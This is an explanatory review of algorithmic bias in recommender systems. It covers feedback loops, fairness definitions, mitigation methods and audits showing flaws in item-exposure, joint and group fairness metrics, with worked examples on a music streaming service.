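# Algorithmic bias in recommender systems: gaps in fairness metrics, in comparisons of methods and in evidence on economic and social costs

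## How recommender systems become biased, and what reviewers say is missing

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicting what that person will click, buy or like. Shops, music and video services, news sites, social networks and job boards use recommenders because nobody can look through a whole catalogue. An item is anything the system recommends, such as a song, a product or a vacancy, and its provider is the person or firm that gains when people see it. In *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022) describe recommenders as allocating resources in society, with users receiving information and items receiving exposure. Exposure is the attention an item can expect when the system shows it.

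Algorithmic bias is a systematic tilt in that allocation that favours some users, items or providers without justification. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which women and older people received less accurate film and music recommendations than other users, and others in which minority items got less exposure. Research on the problem is fairly young: Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues (2023) reviewed 157 papers in *Fairness in Recommender Systems*, and the earliest their search found dates from 2017.

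### From recorded plays to a ranked list

A music streaming service logs what Mara and its other listeners play, skip and save, and trains a model on this log. In a common design, called collaborative filtering, the model gives every listener and every song a short row of numbers. Training adjusts the numbers until multiplying Mara's row with a song's row yields a high score for songs she has played and a low score for most others. Listeners with similar histories end up with similar rows, so the model can also score songs Mara has never heard. If people who share her liking for folk often play a certain jazz trio, the trio's songs score high for her too.

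The service then sorts the songs by score and shows Mara the top of the list. She plays some of them, and the service logs her plays and trains the model again. In this cycle, called the feedback loop, recommendations shape behaviour, and that behaviour becomes the next training data.

### Where bias enters

Chen and colleagues sort biases in recommender systems into seven classes: popularity, position, exposure, selection, conformity and inductive bias, and unfairness. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) call this classification influential in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. Most of these biases have a specific place in Mara's loop.

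Some bias comes from who is in the data and what they chose to record. If few older people use the service, the model has little data on their tastes. People also choose which songs to rate, often those they love or hate (selection bias), and their ratings drift towards those others have already given (conformity bias).

The log also depends on what the service showed before. Mara may not have played a song because she dislikes it, or because she never came across it. A model that treats every missing play as dislike penalizes songs for not having been shown, which is called exposure bias. People also tend to play what is at the top of a list, partly because of its position.

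The model also adds bias. Every model needs assumptions (its inductive bias) to generalise from old songs to new ones, and some assumptions favour hits. A hit has many plays, so it is a safe guess for a listener the service knows little about. This can lead to popularity bias, the tendency to recommend already popular items more often than users' tastes warrant.

Retraining can turn a small chance difference in plays into a large one. Suppose that listeners like two new songs equally well, but one came out a few days earlier and has 60 plays in the log against 50. The service lists the song with more plays first. If 200 people play the first song listed and 100 play the second, the next log holds 260 plays against 150. The gap has grown from 10 to 110, although listeners like the songs equally well. Stoecker and colleagues distinguish this loop, in which a model learns from the results of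 its own predictions, from another in which the system's suggestions change users' preferences. Both can run at the same time, and a log of plays alone is not enough to tell them apart.

Deldjoo and colleagues add that a company may deliberately bias the system, for instance to promote the items that earn it the most, and that the data may accurately reflect an unjust world. Removing a sensitive attribute such as gender or ethnicity from the data is a weak remedy, because other features carry the same information, as when a person's address indicates their ethnicity.

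Statistical bias and unfairness are different things. Wang and colleagues treat fairness as a view about how a system ought to behave, and bias as mainly a statistical matter, such as a difference between what a model learns and the real world. Position bias, in their account, has little to do with fairness. Deldjoo and colleagues add that some items are unpopular because they are poor, and a service that hides them does no wrong. Very active users tend to get better recommendations because the system has more data about them. It is far from clear that this is unfair, though it might be if the less active users never had the same chance to take part. The definition of algorithmic bias therefore depends heavily on the phrase "without a justifying reason", and statistics alone cannot establish whether a difference is justified.

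### Relevance, exposure and NDCG

Relevance is how well an item suits a user. The standard score for a ranked list, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), is higher when relevant items are near the top. In its simplest form, NDCG multiplies each item's relevance by a weight for its position, 1/log₂(position + 1), and adds up the results. It then divides this sum by the highest sum that any ordering of the same items could reach, so a perfect order scores 1.

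Suppose Mara's relevance values are 3 for a folk song, 2 for a jazz piece and 0 for a chart hit, and the service puts the hit first.

| Position | Weight | Item | Relevance to Mara | Relevance × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Chart hit | 0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.63 | Folk song | 3 | 1.89 |
| 3 | 0.50 | Jazz piece | 2 | 1.00 |

The sum is 2.89. The best order (folk, jazz, hit) would give 3 + 2 × 0.63 = 4.26, so the NDCG of the list is 2.89/4.26, or about 0.68.

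In practice nobody knows Mara's true relevance values, so researchers estimate them from past plays. Most researchers test a system by offline evaluation, which uses recorded behaviour and does not show anyone the new recommendations. Such a test can mark down a system for recommending a good song that the old system never showed. For example, the order jazz, folk, hit scores 0.91 by the true values. If the old system never showed Mara the jazz piece, the log has no play for it, so its recorded relevance is 0 and the same list scores only 0.63.

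Position weights can also be used to estimate exposure. If a service shows every listener three songs with predicted relevance of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79, in that order, the weights in the table give the top song 47 percent of the exposure and the bottom song 23 percent. The top song gets about twice the exposure of the bottom song, although its predicted relevance is only about 2.5 percent higher. The weights are a convention, and real attention may fall faster or more slowly down the list.

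These quantities can be used to define the main kinds of fairness in the literature. User fairness means that the system serves users equally well, for example that women and men get lists with the same average NDCG. Item fairness means that items or their providers receive a fair share of exposure. Both can be assessed as group fairness, which compares averages between groups, or as individual fairness, which compares single users or items with one another. A system can satisfy one and fail the other. For example, two groups of artists may have equal average exposure even though one star in each group receives nearly all of that group's exposure.

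### Before, during and after training

A mitigation method is a change meant to reduce bias, and reviewers sort such methods by the point at which they act.

Before training, engineers can alter the data. The streaming service might give plays of little-known artists more weight, or drop some of the plays of hits, so that the model learns from more balanced data. During training, engineers can change what the model is trained to do, usually by adding a penalty to the error being minimised. The penalty might grow with the difference in accuracy between younger and older listeners. After training, they can reorder the model's finished list without changing the model, which is called re-ranking.

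Suppose the model has found Mara's ideal order (folk, jazz, hit), and the service re-ranks the list by moving the jazz piece to the top because its provider has had little exposure. The weight of the jazz piece rises from 0.63 to 1, and Mara's NDCG falls from 1 to 0.91. Here the provider gains exposure, but Mara gets a worse list. Re-ranking can also benefit both provider and listener when it removes a false preference for hits.

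Deldjoo and colleagues found comparatively few methods that change the data. They suspect that re-ranking is common because a company can easily add it to a system it already runs. Stoecker and colleagues found a different distribution, but they looked only at methods tested over repeated retraining or with live users. Of their 24 studies, 17 changed how the model is trained, 3 changed the output, 2 changed the data and 2 added a new component to the system.

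### What the reviews find missing

The broadest complaint, made by Deldjoo and colleagues, is that most authors take a mathematical definition of fairness as given and build an algorithm to satisfy it, without saying who is owed fair treatment or why. The choice of definition can greatly change the target. Suppose women recorded 30 percent of the songs in a catalogue, and their songs account for 40 percent of the total relevance to listeners. Their fair share of exposure is 50 percent if women and men should get equal exposure, 30 percent if exposure should match their share of the catalogue, and 40 percent if it should match their share of relevance. All three targets appear in the literature, and equal shares are the most common. Because a re-ranker can meet any of them, researchers need a separate reason for choosing one.

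More than a third of the papers in the same review used MovieLens, a family of film-rating datasets, some of which contain no sensitive attributes. Deldjoo and colleagues see a danger here that earlier critics of fair machine learning called the abstraction trap, in which researchers simplify a problem until their tools fit it and lose the features of the real setting that determine what would be fair. Only a few papers covered job recommendation, where discrimination is a subject of public debate.

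Reviewers also report faults in the fairness metrics themselves. *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (2025) summarises tests in which some fairness metrics proved mathematically flawed, some stayed close to zero whatever the level of fairness, and some duplicated others. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that certain metrics for individual items constantly indicate near-perfect fairness even when exposure is highly unequal. The two works draw on the same audits, so they are not independent evidence, but any reader can check a flaw in a formula. People who build recommenders also lack guidance. In *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), a study of practitioners at large technology companies, half of the practitioners interviewed had difficulty reusing fairness metrics that their own companies had developed earlier.

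The reviews are less direct about comparisons between methods. Deldjoo and colleagues infer from the many newly proposed ways of evaluating fairness that the field has no standard procedure. They also found that most papers came with neither code nor data, which makes it hard for others to run the methods side by side. The most explicit statement comes from *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* by Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), which covers a newer and narrower class of systems, recommenders built on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. Their results depend on the model, the wording of the prompt, the set of candidate items and the definition of the groups, so figures from different papers can hardly be compared. Many papers also report a single run, although such a model can give a different list each time. These reviewers' judgements come from reading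 papers and do not show which method would perform best under equal conditions.

Most studies also do not test whether a mitigation method keeps working as the recommender is retrained. Stoecker and colleagues screened 347 papers and found 24 that tested a method in a live setting or in a simulation in which the model keeps learning. The 347 came from a broad keyword search, so 24 in 347 is not the share of mitigation research that does this. A survey of work on popularity bias, which they cite, gives a better idea of the proportion, since 115 of its 127 studies used offline tests without updating the model. Going by the percentages in Stoecker and colleagues' results, 13 of the 24 papers measured only performance, 4 only fairness and 7 both, although their abstract gives the last figure as six. A method that looks fair when tested may therefore stop working after a few rounds of retraining,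 and most studies are not set up to detect this.

The reviews give the least support to the claim that little is known about harm to people and society, at least in that form. Deldjoo and colleagues counted research methods and found that, of 83 technical papers, 6 involved people in the experiments and 3 reported field tests. They conclude that the practical impact of this line of research is "not entirely clear yet", which concerns the benefits of fairness methods more than the harm that biased systems do. One study they cite shows why tests with people matter. A method for job recommendation made the results fairer by the chosen metric without reducing accuracy, yet participants in a user study preferred the original recommendations. The review *Algorithmic bias* comes closer to supporting the claim about harm. It finds that most studies discuss the ethical and legal implications of bias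 conceptually and only a limited number examine them empirically, but it covers algorithms of every kind, not just recommenders.

*A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) gathered 144 articles that measure the effects of recommenders, including inequality and the concentration of attention on a few items. The articles cover social media, online retail, maps and travel services, and generative AI. They don't cover recruitment as a separate area, and they include housing only through holiday-rental sites such as Airbnb, so the survey provides little evidence on settings where bias could deprive someone of a job or a home.

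The survey also explains why firm evidence is scarce. To show that a recommender caused an effect, researchers need a controlled study, in which one group of users gets one version of the system and a comparable group gets another. Companies often run such trials, called A/B tests, but restrict outsiders' access to the results. Even a good trial is less reliable on a social platform, because people in the two groups influence each other. Without access, outsiders mostly observe users or run simulations, and their findings can conflict. On YouTube, one team in the survey ran 100,000 automated accounts and found that recommendations led right-leaning users towards more extreme channels, whereas another team studied the browsing histories of 310,000 real users and found little evidence of this. Much of the difference may arise because the automated accounts followed a script, while the real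 users followed their own interests.

These complaints lead to three questions about any study of a biased recommender. Did the researchers use a fairness metric that responds to changes in the allocation and fits a stated view of who is owed what? Did they compare methods using the same data, tuning effort and metrics? Did they measure a real consequence, such as a job application, an artist's income or a flat viewing, or only a number computed from a log?

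## An audit of the metrics for fairness to individual items

*The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* counts more than 30 metrics that researchers have used for fairness in recommender systems, some of which were proposed without an examination of their limits. A group at the University of Copenhagen has since done much of that work. *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2023) made the first critical comparison of metrics based on how often items appear in users' lists, regardless of relevance. Later papers examined metrics that combine exposure with relevance, and metrics of fairness to users. Rampisela's doctoral thesis, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, collects six of these papers, four of them on individual items.

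### Five metrics of exposure

If a service has n items and shows each of its m users k different items, it fills km recommendation slots. Let xᵢ be the number of users who get item i. In their simplest form, the five most important metrics in the audit depend only on these counts, not on an item's position in the list.

- **Jain's index** comes from research on computer networks. It is (km)² divided by n × Σxᵢ². Squaring gives large counts extra weight, so the index falls when a few items take many slots. Equal counts give 1.
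- **The Gini index** comes from the study of income inequality. It is half the average difference between two items' counts, divided by the mean count. To compute it, sort the counts from smallest to largest, multiply the j-th count by 2j − n − 1, add up the results and divide by n × km. Equal counts give 0, so here a lower score is fairer.
- **Entropy** treats each item's share of the slots, pᵢ = xᵢ/km, as a probability and computes −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. With logarithms to base n, equal counts give 1.
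- **Qualification Fairness** is the share of items that appear in at least one list. Its formula is the same as that of coverage, an older measure of diversity.
- **The fraction of satisfied items** is the share of items that get at least km/n recommendations, rounded down. This threshold is the equal share.

Suppose Mara's streaming service had only four songs and six listeners, and showed each listener two songs. It would make 12 recommendations, so an equal share would be 3 per song. The table compares two ways of dividing them.

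| Metric | (0,4,4,4) | (2,2,2,6) | Fairer allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.25 | 0.25 | Tie |
| Jain's index | 0.75 | 0.75 | Tie |
| Entropy, leaving out unseen songs | 0.79 | 0.90 | (2,2,2,6) |
| Qualification Fairness (coverage) | 3/4 | 4/4 | (2,2,2,6) |
| Fraction of satisfied items | 3/4 | 1/4 | (0,4,4,4) |

The squared counts add up to 48 in both cases (3 × 16, or 3 × 4 + 36), so Jain's index is 144/(4 × 48) = 0.75. The Gini index weights the sorted counts by −3, −1, 1 and 3. Both weighted sums are 12, so the index is 12/(4 × 12) = 0.25.

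These outcomes are very different for the musicians. Under (0,4,4,4), one song is never recommended. Under (2,2,2,6), every song is recommended, but one gets half the slots and the other three get less than an equal share. Coverage measures only whether a song appears at all, while the fraction of satisfied items counts a song with two recommendations the same as a song with none. A developer could therefore cite an established metric to call either allocation fairer.

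### Undefined and unreachable scores

Some metrics can be undefined. Entropy uses the logarithm of each item's share, and zero has no logarithm, so a single unseen item, like the first song in (0,4,4,4), leaves the metric without a value. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* reports that this happened with all seven recommenders on all six datasets in its experiments. The correction is to sum over only the items that appear in some list. This is uncontroversial because information theory has long counted 0 × log 0 as 0 by convention.

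Other metrics have a nominal range that no recommender can fully cover. The Gini index reaches 1 only if one item fills every slot, which would mean showing a user the same item several times in one list. Without such repeats, the index peaks at 1 − k/n, when every user gets the same k items from a catalogue of n. With ten slots per user, that limit is 0.996 for a catalogue of 2,823 items but 0.5 for an insurer with 20 products. A score of 0.4 is therefore close to the worst possible for this insurer, though it looks moderate on a scale from 0 to 1.

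The best score can also be unattainable, which makes raw scores from different datasets hard to compare. A service that recommends ten items to each of 100 users has 1,000 slots to fill. If its catalogue holds 1,000 items, it can show every item once and reach a Jain's index of 1. If the catalogue holds 5,000 items, it can reach at most 0.2, by never repeating an item. A score of 0.2 is therefore the best possible result with the larger catalogue but a poor one with the smaller. A smaller obstacle arises when the slots do not divide evenly among the items, as with four slots and three items, where one item has to get an extra recommendation.

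The proposed correction rescales each score so that the scale runs from the worst attainable allocation to the best. For a metric where higher is fairer, the formula is (score − worst)/(best − worst). In the example with four songs, the worst case is (0,0,6,6), where everybody sees the same two songs, and both the Gini index and Jain's index are 0.5. For either allocation in the table, the corrected Gini index is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, and the corrected Jain's index is (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Both allocations are therefore halfway between the attainable extremes, which is not clear from the raw scores of 0.25 and 0.75.

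The correction for the fraction of satisfied items can produce scores below 0, the bottom of the scale. The thesis again takes the worst case to be the one where everybody sees the same k items, which gives a fraction of 1/2 in the example. But (2,2,2,6) has a fraction of only 1/4, so its corrected score is (1/4 − 1/2)/(1 − 1/2) = −0.5. The error before rescaling is at most k/n, so it hardly matters in a catalogue of thousands of items. It can matter in small catalogues, where the corrections make the most difference.

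The thesis also describes defects that rescaling cannot fix. When a service has fewer slots than items, the equal share rounds down to zero. Every item then counts as satisfied, including those nobody sees, so the fraction is always 1. The thesis advises never using the metric in that situation.

Coverage has a different weakness, since it ignores how often each item is recommended. If three users get two slots each from a catalogue of five items, the allocations (2,2,2,0,0) and (3,2,1,0,0) both have a coverage of 0.6. Jain's index is 0.6 for the first and 0.51 for the second, so the thesis suggests using Jain's index where repetition matters.

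Individual fairness usually means that similar individuals get similar treatment, but few of the metrics depend on whether items are similar. The one exposure metric that does, violation of coverage disparity, penalises unequal exposure only between similar items. Its score therefore depends on how the researcher measures similarity. In one example, the same recommendation lists score 0.5 under one description of the items and 0, the fairest score, under another.

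### Agreement on real data

The Copenhagen group computed the original and corrected metrics on six public datasets: one on music, one on films, one on books and three of Amazon ratings. After users and items with fewer than five interactions were removed, the datasets ranged from 1,644 users and 791 items to 11,750 users and 9,462 items. Seven recommenders each produced ten recommendations per user. The table gives results for three of them on the music dataset, Lastfm. One recommends the most popular items to everybody. BPR learns to rank items a user has chosen above those the user has not chosen. MultiVAE is a neural network that compresses a user's history and reconstructs it.

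| Score on Lastfm | Most popular | BPR | MultiVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG (relevance) | 0.063 | 0.223 | 0.219 |
| Jain's index, corrected | 0.002 | 0.078 | 0.132 |
| Fraction of satisfied items, corrected | 0.006 | 0.169 | 0.228 |
| Qualification Fairness, corrected | 0.006 | 0.426 | 0.682 |
| Entropy, corrected | 0.096 | 0.656 | 0.763 |
| Gini index, corrected (lower is fairer) | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.775 |

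All five metrics rank the three recommenders in the same order, but their scores suggest very different conclusions. MultiVAE's lists look highly unequal by Jain's index and fairly equal by entropy, even though both corrected metrics run from 0 to 1 and can reach either end. The corrections therefore make it easier to place a score between the best and worst cases of its own metric, but they do not make a 0.7 on one metric equivalent to a 0.7 on another.

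Two further metrics, which compare an item's exposure with what it would get from random lists, were more seriously misleading. Both treat 0 as perfectly fair. One of them, individual-user-to-individual-item disparity, gave every recommender on Lastfm the same score, 0.00097, including the popularity recommender, which showed only 27 of the 2,823 items across all users. The scores were identical because each user's ten slots carry the same ten position weights whichever items fill them, so the sum never changes within one round of recommendations. The other metric first adds up each item's exposure across users and does respond to changes, but its scores on Lastfm ranged from 0.00002 to 0.0007, so even the popularity recommender looks almost perfectly fair.

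The researchers ranked the seven recommenders by each metric and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Excluding the metric with a constant score, τ between exposure metrics was 0.71 to 1 on Lastfm and 0.81 to 1 on the film data. The exception was violation of coverage disparity on Lastfm, at 0.43 to 0.71. Each corrected metric agreed perfectly with its original because rescaling does not change an order. Seven recommenders make only 21 pairs, so a τ of 0.71 means that two metrics disagreed about three of them. The agreement is useful for anyone who only wants to know which of several systems spreads exposure more evenly, but it provides less support for choosing between two close competitors.

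An artificial test shows how far the metrics can diverge. The group simulated 1,000 users and 10,000 items, started with the same ten items in every list, and replaced them step by step with items that nobody had yet seen. When nine of the ten slots held new items, coverage, entropy and the fraction of satisfied items were all about 0.9, but Jain's index was still close to 0. It was low because one item still had a tenth of all the exposure, even though exposure was nearly equal among the rest. That item appeared 1,000 times and 9,000 others appeared once each, so the index was 10⁸/(10⁴ × 1,009,000), or about 0.01.

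Based on these results, the thesis advises using the original metrics to compare systems on the same data, and the corrected versions to judge how close one system comes to the fairest attainable lists. It discourages using the metrics based on random lists or on item similarity.

### Metrics that combine exposure with relevance

Equal exposure does not depend on whether anybody wants an item. Joint metrics are meant to include relevance, generally on the principle that more relevant items deserve more exposure. The thesis examines nine joint metrics, counting separately two versions of one metric and two metrics that are mirror images of each other.

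| Joint metric | What it measures | What its rankings resemble |
|---|---|---|
| Inequity of amortized attention | Gap between each item's exposure to a user and its relevance to that user | Relevance metrics |
| Hellinger distance | Gap between the distribution of relevance and that of expected clicks | Relevance metrics |
| Individual-user-to-individual-item fairness | Gap from a target in which a user's relevant items share exposure equally | Relevance metrics |
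| All-users-to-individual-item fairness | The same gap, after adding up each item's exposure across users | Exposure metrics |
| Individual fairness disparity (two versions) | Differences between pairs of items in exposure divided by, or multiplied by, relevance | Exposure metrics, on some datasets |
| Mean max envy | What an item would gain by taking over another item's slots | Exposure metrics |
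| Item better-off and item worse-off | Share of items that do at least 10 percent better, or worse, than under random ranking | Neither consistently |

The last column comes from a test on four datasets covering music, beauty products, short videos and films. Four recommenders each produced two sets of lists, one in the model's original order and one after a re-ranker had promoted rarely shown items. The metrics that resemble relevance metrics correlated with them at a τ of 0.57 to 1. On the music and video data, the same metrics correlated negatively with the exposure metrics, at −0.79 to −0.57. Part of that negative correlation comes from the set-up, because half the lists came from a re-ranker that often sacrificed relevance for exposure. On Lastfm, for instance, it cut the NDCG of one recommender from 0.245 to 0.119 and raised its Jain's index from 0.042 to 0.094. A balanced joint metric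 should still reflect both changes, and none of the nine did so reliably. Someone who used the Hellinger distance to tune a system for fairness would largely be tuning it for accuracy.

The scales of these metrics differ even more than those of the exposure metrics. On the film data, item worse-off was between 0.91 and 0.99 for every set of lists, where 1 is the worst score. For the same lists, the Hellinger distance was around 0.25, and all-users-to-individual-item fairness rounded to 0.000, the best score.

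The scores are near zero because the metrics divide by the number of items in the catalogue. Inequity of amortized attention, for example, adds up the absolute differences between exposure and relevance across all items for each user, then divides the total by the number of items. Suppose a user has ten relevant items in a catalogue of 10,000 and gets ten recommendations. The metric's position weights fall evenly from 1 at the top to 0 at the tenth place and add up to 5. If none of the relevant items appears, the total difference is 10 + 5 and the score is 15/10,000 = 0.0015. If all ten appear, the total is 10 − 5 and the score is 0.0005. The scores of a useless list and an ideal one therefore differ by only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers ran the artificial test on the joint metrics, inserting items that were both relevant and unseen, five of the nine stayed between 0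 and 0.0015 throughout. Scores for individual fairness disparity even got worse as the lists improved.

Missing data is also a problem for joint metrics, because several of them require relevance values for items the user never saw. Suppose a user's list consists of two relevant items from a catalogue of five, and the relevance of the other three is unknown. For the same list, inequity of amortized attention is 0.2 if the other three are all irrelevant, which is the usual assumption, and 0.8 if they are all relevant.

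Some formulas fail in ordinary conditions. Inequity of amortized attention divides by zero when an app shows a single recommendation, and item better-off does so when an item is relevant to no one. Mean max envy sometimes cannot reach 0. With two users, three slots each and three items that both users like, some envy between items is unavoidable, and the lowest possible score from one fixed list per user is 1/18.

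The thesis redefines the formulas that divide by zero and rescales four of the nine metrics between each user's best and worst possible lists, assuming that every item is either relevant or not. This work also shows that two metrics disagree about which list is fairest. Inequity of amortized attention is lowest, and so fairest, when the list contains as many relevant items as possible, whereas individual fairness disparity is fairest when the list contains as few as possible, because relevant items that all go unseen are treated equally. Rescaling makes a perfect score on individual fairness disparity attainable, but the list that earns it still serves neither the user nor the providers of the relevant items.

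### Distance to a Pareto frontier

After these results, the Copenhagen group at first advised measuring fairness and relevance separately. But when one system leads on relevance and another on fairness, it is unclear which is better, so the group proposed a method called Distance to Pareto Frontier (DPFR). A set of recommendations is Pareto-optimal if no other set improves one score without lowering the other, and the Pareto frontier consists of all such optimal trade-offs.

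The method takes one existing relevance metric and one exposure metric. An algorithm first uses the recorded choices in the test data to build the most relevant lists possible. It then changes them step by step to spread exposure more evenly, until they reach the fairest possible score on the exposure metric. The pairs of relevance and exposure scores along the way form the frontier. The researcher picks a point on it with a weight α, where 0.5 gives fairness and relevance equal importance and selects the midpoint. A recommender's final score is its distance from that point, so lower is better.

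*Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how measuring distance from the midpoint of the Pareto frontier differs from averaging fairness and relevance scores. Of three models, A is the fairest, B is the most relevant, and C lies between them. Their average scores are 0.55 for A, 0.425 for B and 0.5 for C, so A ranks first. Their distances from the midpoint are 0.582, 0.578 and 0.376, so C, the closest, ranks first by a wide margin. An average lets a high score on one metric make up for a low score on the other, without accounting for which scores are attainable on the data.

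In their robustness analysis, Rampisela and colleagues used four recommenders and three fairness-aware re-rankers on six real datasets. They found no consistent association between DPFR and existing metrics, whether these measured fairness, relevance or both. The gap was wider on larger datasets, and wider for relevance metrics that account for an item's position, such as NDCG, than for those that only count relevant items. They also compared their frontier with the true one, found by listing every possible solution, and tried artificial recommendations and different distance formulas and values of α. They conclude that DPFR is more robust than existing joint metrics.

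That conclusion fits the known defects of the joint metrics, but a disagreement between DPFR and another metric does not show which is right. It shows that the other metric cannot replace DPFR, which matters only to someone who already accepts distance from the frontier as the standard. Three features of the method are relevant to whether to accept that standard.

The algorithm builds the frontier using data on which items each user went on to choose. No working recommender has that data in advance, so a recommender's distance from the frontier reflects both avoidable unfairness and the ordinary difficulty of prediction. Gaps in the recorded choices also affect the frontier.

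Choosing the weight α is a value judgement, but a visible one. The joint metrics fix the balance inside their formulas, often at one extreme. A music service and a recruitment site could reasonably choose different weights, and their scores would then measure different things.

Measuring distance from a single point can also penalise an improvement. Suppose the chosen point has a relevance of 0.8 and a fairness of 0.6, and two systems both have a relevance of 0.2. The system with a fairness of 0.6 has a straight-line distance of 0.60 from the point. The system with a fairness of 0.8 has a distance of √(0.36 + 0.04) = 0.63 and gets the worse score, although it is fairer and just as relevant. DPFR is therefore best read alongside the separate relevance and fairness scores.

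### What formal tests leave open

*The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* condenses the audit into five questions for anyone who designs a metric. Does the formula break down for any inputs? What is the metric's range, and how should people interpret it? Which inputs give the highest and lowest scores? How sensitive is the metric to changes in the input? Does it lead to the same conclusion as an existing metric? The paper calls these questions a bare minimum. A metric could pass all five and still measure something that nobody is entitled to.

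Whether equal exposure is a proper aim depends on what is being recommended. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* gives the example of a film service that recommends niche films to a general audience. Every exposure metric would improve, but many viewers would be worse off, and measuring that harm would require a separate model. The thesis contrasts this with a recruitment site where the items are applicants. If the site ranks two similarly qualified applicants far apart, the lower one may lose a livelihood. The case for treating similar items equally is much weaker for films, because nobody has a right to have their film watched.

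The choice between (0,4,4,4) and (2,2,2,6) depends on similar considerations. If a new musician mainly needs a first chance to be heard, coverage is the better metric. If two recommendations are too few to bring in any listeners, the fraction of satisfied items comes closer to measuring what matters, but the threshold should then come from evidence about listeners, not from dividing the number of slots by the number of songs.

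The metrics also count items rather than providers, who are the people with a stake in the outcome. If one record company owns the last three songs, it gets all 12 recommendations under (0,4,4,4) and 10 under (2,2,2,6), but the Gini index is the same for both allocations, and so is Jain's index. A company could also raise its share of an equal allocation by splitting an album into more tracks.

Evidence about what people consider fair is limited. The thesis cites user studies in which some of the ideas of fairness people valued were closer to privacy, inclusion and transparency than to what offline metrics measure. Rampisela and co-authors want developers, social scientists, ethicists and policymakers to choose metrics together, and note that discussions of AI policy often omit them. If a rule required "fair exposure" without naming a metric, a company with four songs could defend either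 allocation.

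## Comparisons of the metrics for fairness to users and groups

Disputes about discrimination usually concern groups, such as women and men, more than individual songs or listeners. In *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results*, an early comparison of fairness metrics for groups of providers, Raj and Ekstrand (2022) rewrote the published formulas in a common notation and ran them on the same data. One group is usually "protected", meaning that its members share a trait on which the system should not discriminate.

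### Three ways to compare groups of providers

Most of these metrics start with a group's share of exposure, which is the sum of its items' position weights divided by the sum of all the weights. They differ in what they compare that share with. The formulas below come from Raj and Ekstrand's *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (2020), an earlier version of the work.

One family of metrics compares groups' exposure with their size. Attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF) is Δ(E, p), where Δ is a measure of distance between the groups' shares of exposure (E) and their target shares (p). The target can be equal shares or each group's share of the catalogue.

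Other metrics compare exposure with relevance. The exposed utility ratio (EUR) is (E₁/Y₁)/(E₂/Y₂), where E is a group's exposure and Y is the relevance that its items contribute. A ratio of 1 is fair. Expected exposure loss (EEL) is Σ(E − E*)² over the groups, where E* is a group's average exposure in ideal rankings, which put more relevant items first and order ties at random.

Pairwise metrics measure how often the more relevant of two items is ranked higher, without using exposure. Each pair has one item from each group, and the two items differ in relevance. A₁₂ is the share of correctly ordered pairs among those where group 1 has the more relevant item, and A₂₁ is the same share for pairs where group 2 has it. The metric is A₂₁ − A₁₂, which is 0 when the ranking is fair.

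Suppose Mara gets four songs, by a man, a woman, a woman and a man, with relevance of 4, 1, 1 and 0. No other order would suit her better. If the four positions have exposure weights of 1.00, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43, the women get 44.1 percent of the exposure. They recorded half the songs and account for a third of the total relevance.

| Metric | Result for Mara's list | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| AWRF (simple difference, target 50 percent) | 44.1 − 50 = −5.9 points | Women get too little exposure |
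| EUR | (0.441/2)/(0.559/4) = 1.58 | Women get too much exposure |
| EEL | 0 | Fair |
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% − 100% = 0 | Fair |

EUR and EEL both take relevance into account but give different results. The top song is four times as relevant as the next one, but the top position has only 1.6 times the weight of the second. Even if both women's songs were at the bottom, they would have 36 percent of the exposure, so no order of these songs gives an EUR of 1.

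### Assumed attention, missing labels and group size

Raj and Ekstrand applied the metrics to book recommendations and to searches for scholarly articles. Four algorithms recommended books to 5,000 users of the website GoodReads, with female authors as the protected group. The search results came from teams in the fair-ranking contest at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), and the groups reflected the economic development of the authors' countries.

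The metrics often ranked the systems differently, and pairs of metrics that agreed on one dataset often disagreed on another. In the earlier version, the most consistent pair was EEL and AWRF with equal shares as the target. In the 2022 version, it was AWRF and FAIR, which measures whether the protected group is under-represented near the top of the list. One of the earlier comparisons involved only four systems and another only five, so reversing the order of just two systems changes the correlation considerably.

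The results also depended on the assumed attention to each position. In a common model, the user stops after each item with a fixed probability s, so position k has a weight of s(1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹. In the sensitivity analysis for *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results*, Raj and Ekstrand found that the choice of s affected almost all the metrics. In Mara's list, the women get 40 percent of the exposure if s is 0.5 and 19 percent if it is 0.8. They have a third of the relevance, so the list favours them under the first assumption and disadvantages them under the second. Choosing the better assumption requires data on real users. The problem grows when a page shows items in a grid, because people may not read it from top to bottom. *Towards Measuring Fairness in Grid Layout in Recommender Systems* (2023) applies AWRF and EEL to such pages, and both metrics still need a model of how people browse.

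Missing group labels are another difficulty. Researchers can leave unlabelled items out or treat "unknown" as a separate group. If nobody knows the gender of the artist at the top of Mara's list, the women's share of exposure is 72 percent when that artist is left out and 44 percent when "unknown" is a group. Raj and Ekstrand excluded one family of metrics, partly because it rates a list with fewer than ten labelled items as perfectly fair.

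AWRF can score equally unfair rankings differently depending on group size. Suppose a list of ten songs ranks the women's songs last. If there is one such song, it gets 6 percent of the exposure against a target of 10 percent, a gap of about 4 percentage points. If there are five, they get 35 percent against a target of 50 percent, a gap of 15 points. Both orders are as bad for women as possible, but AWRF makes the first look much less serious. Pairwise statistical parity, which compares how often each group's items rank above the other's regardless of relevance, gives the worst possible score in both cases. Its weakness is that a swap at the bottom of the list counts as much as a swap at the top.

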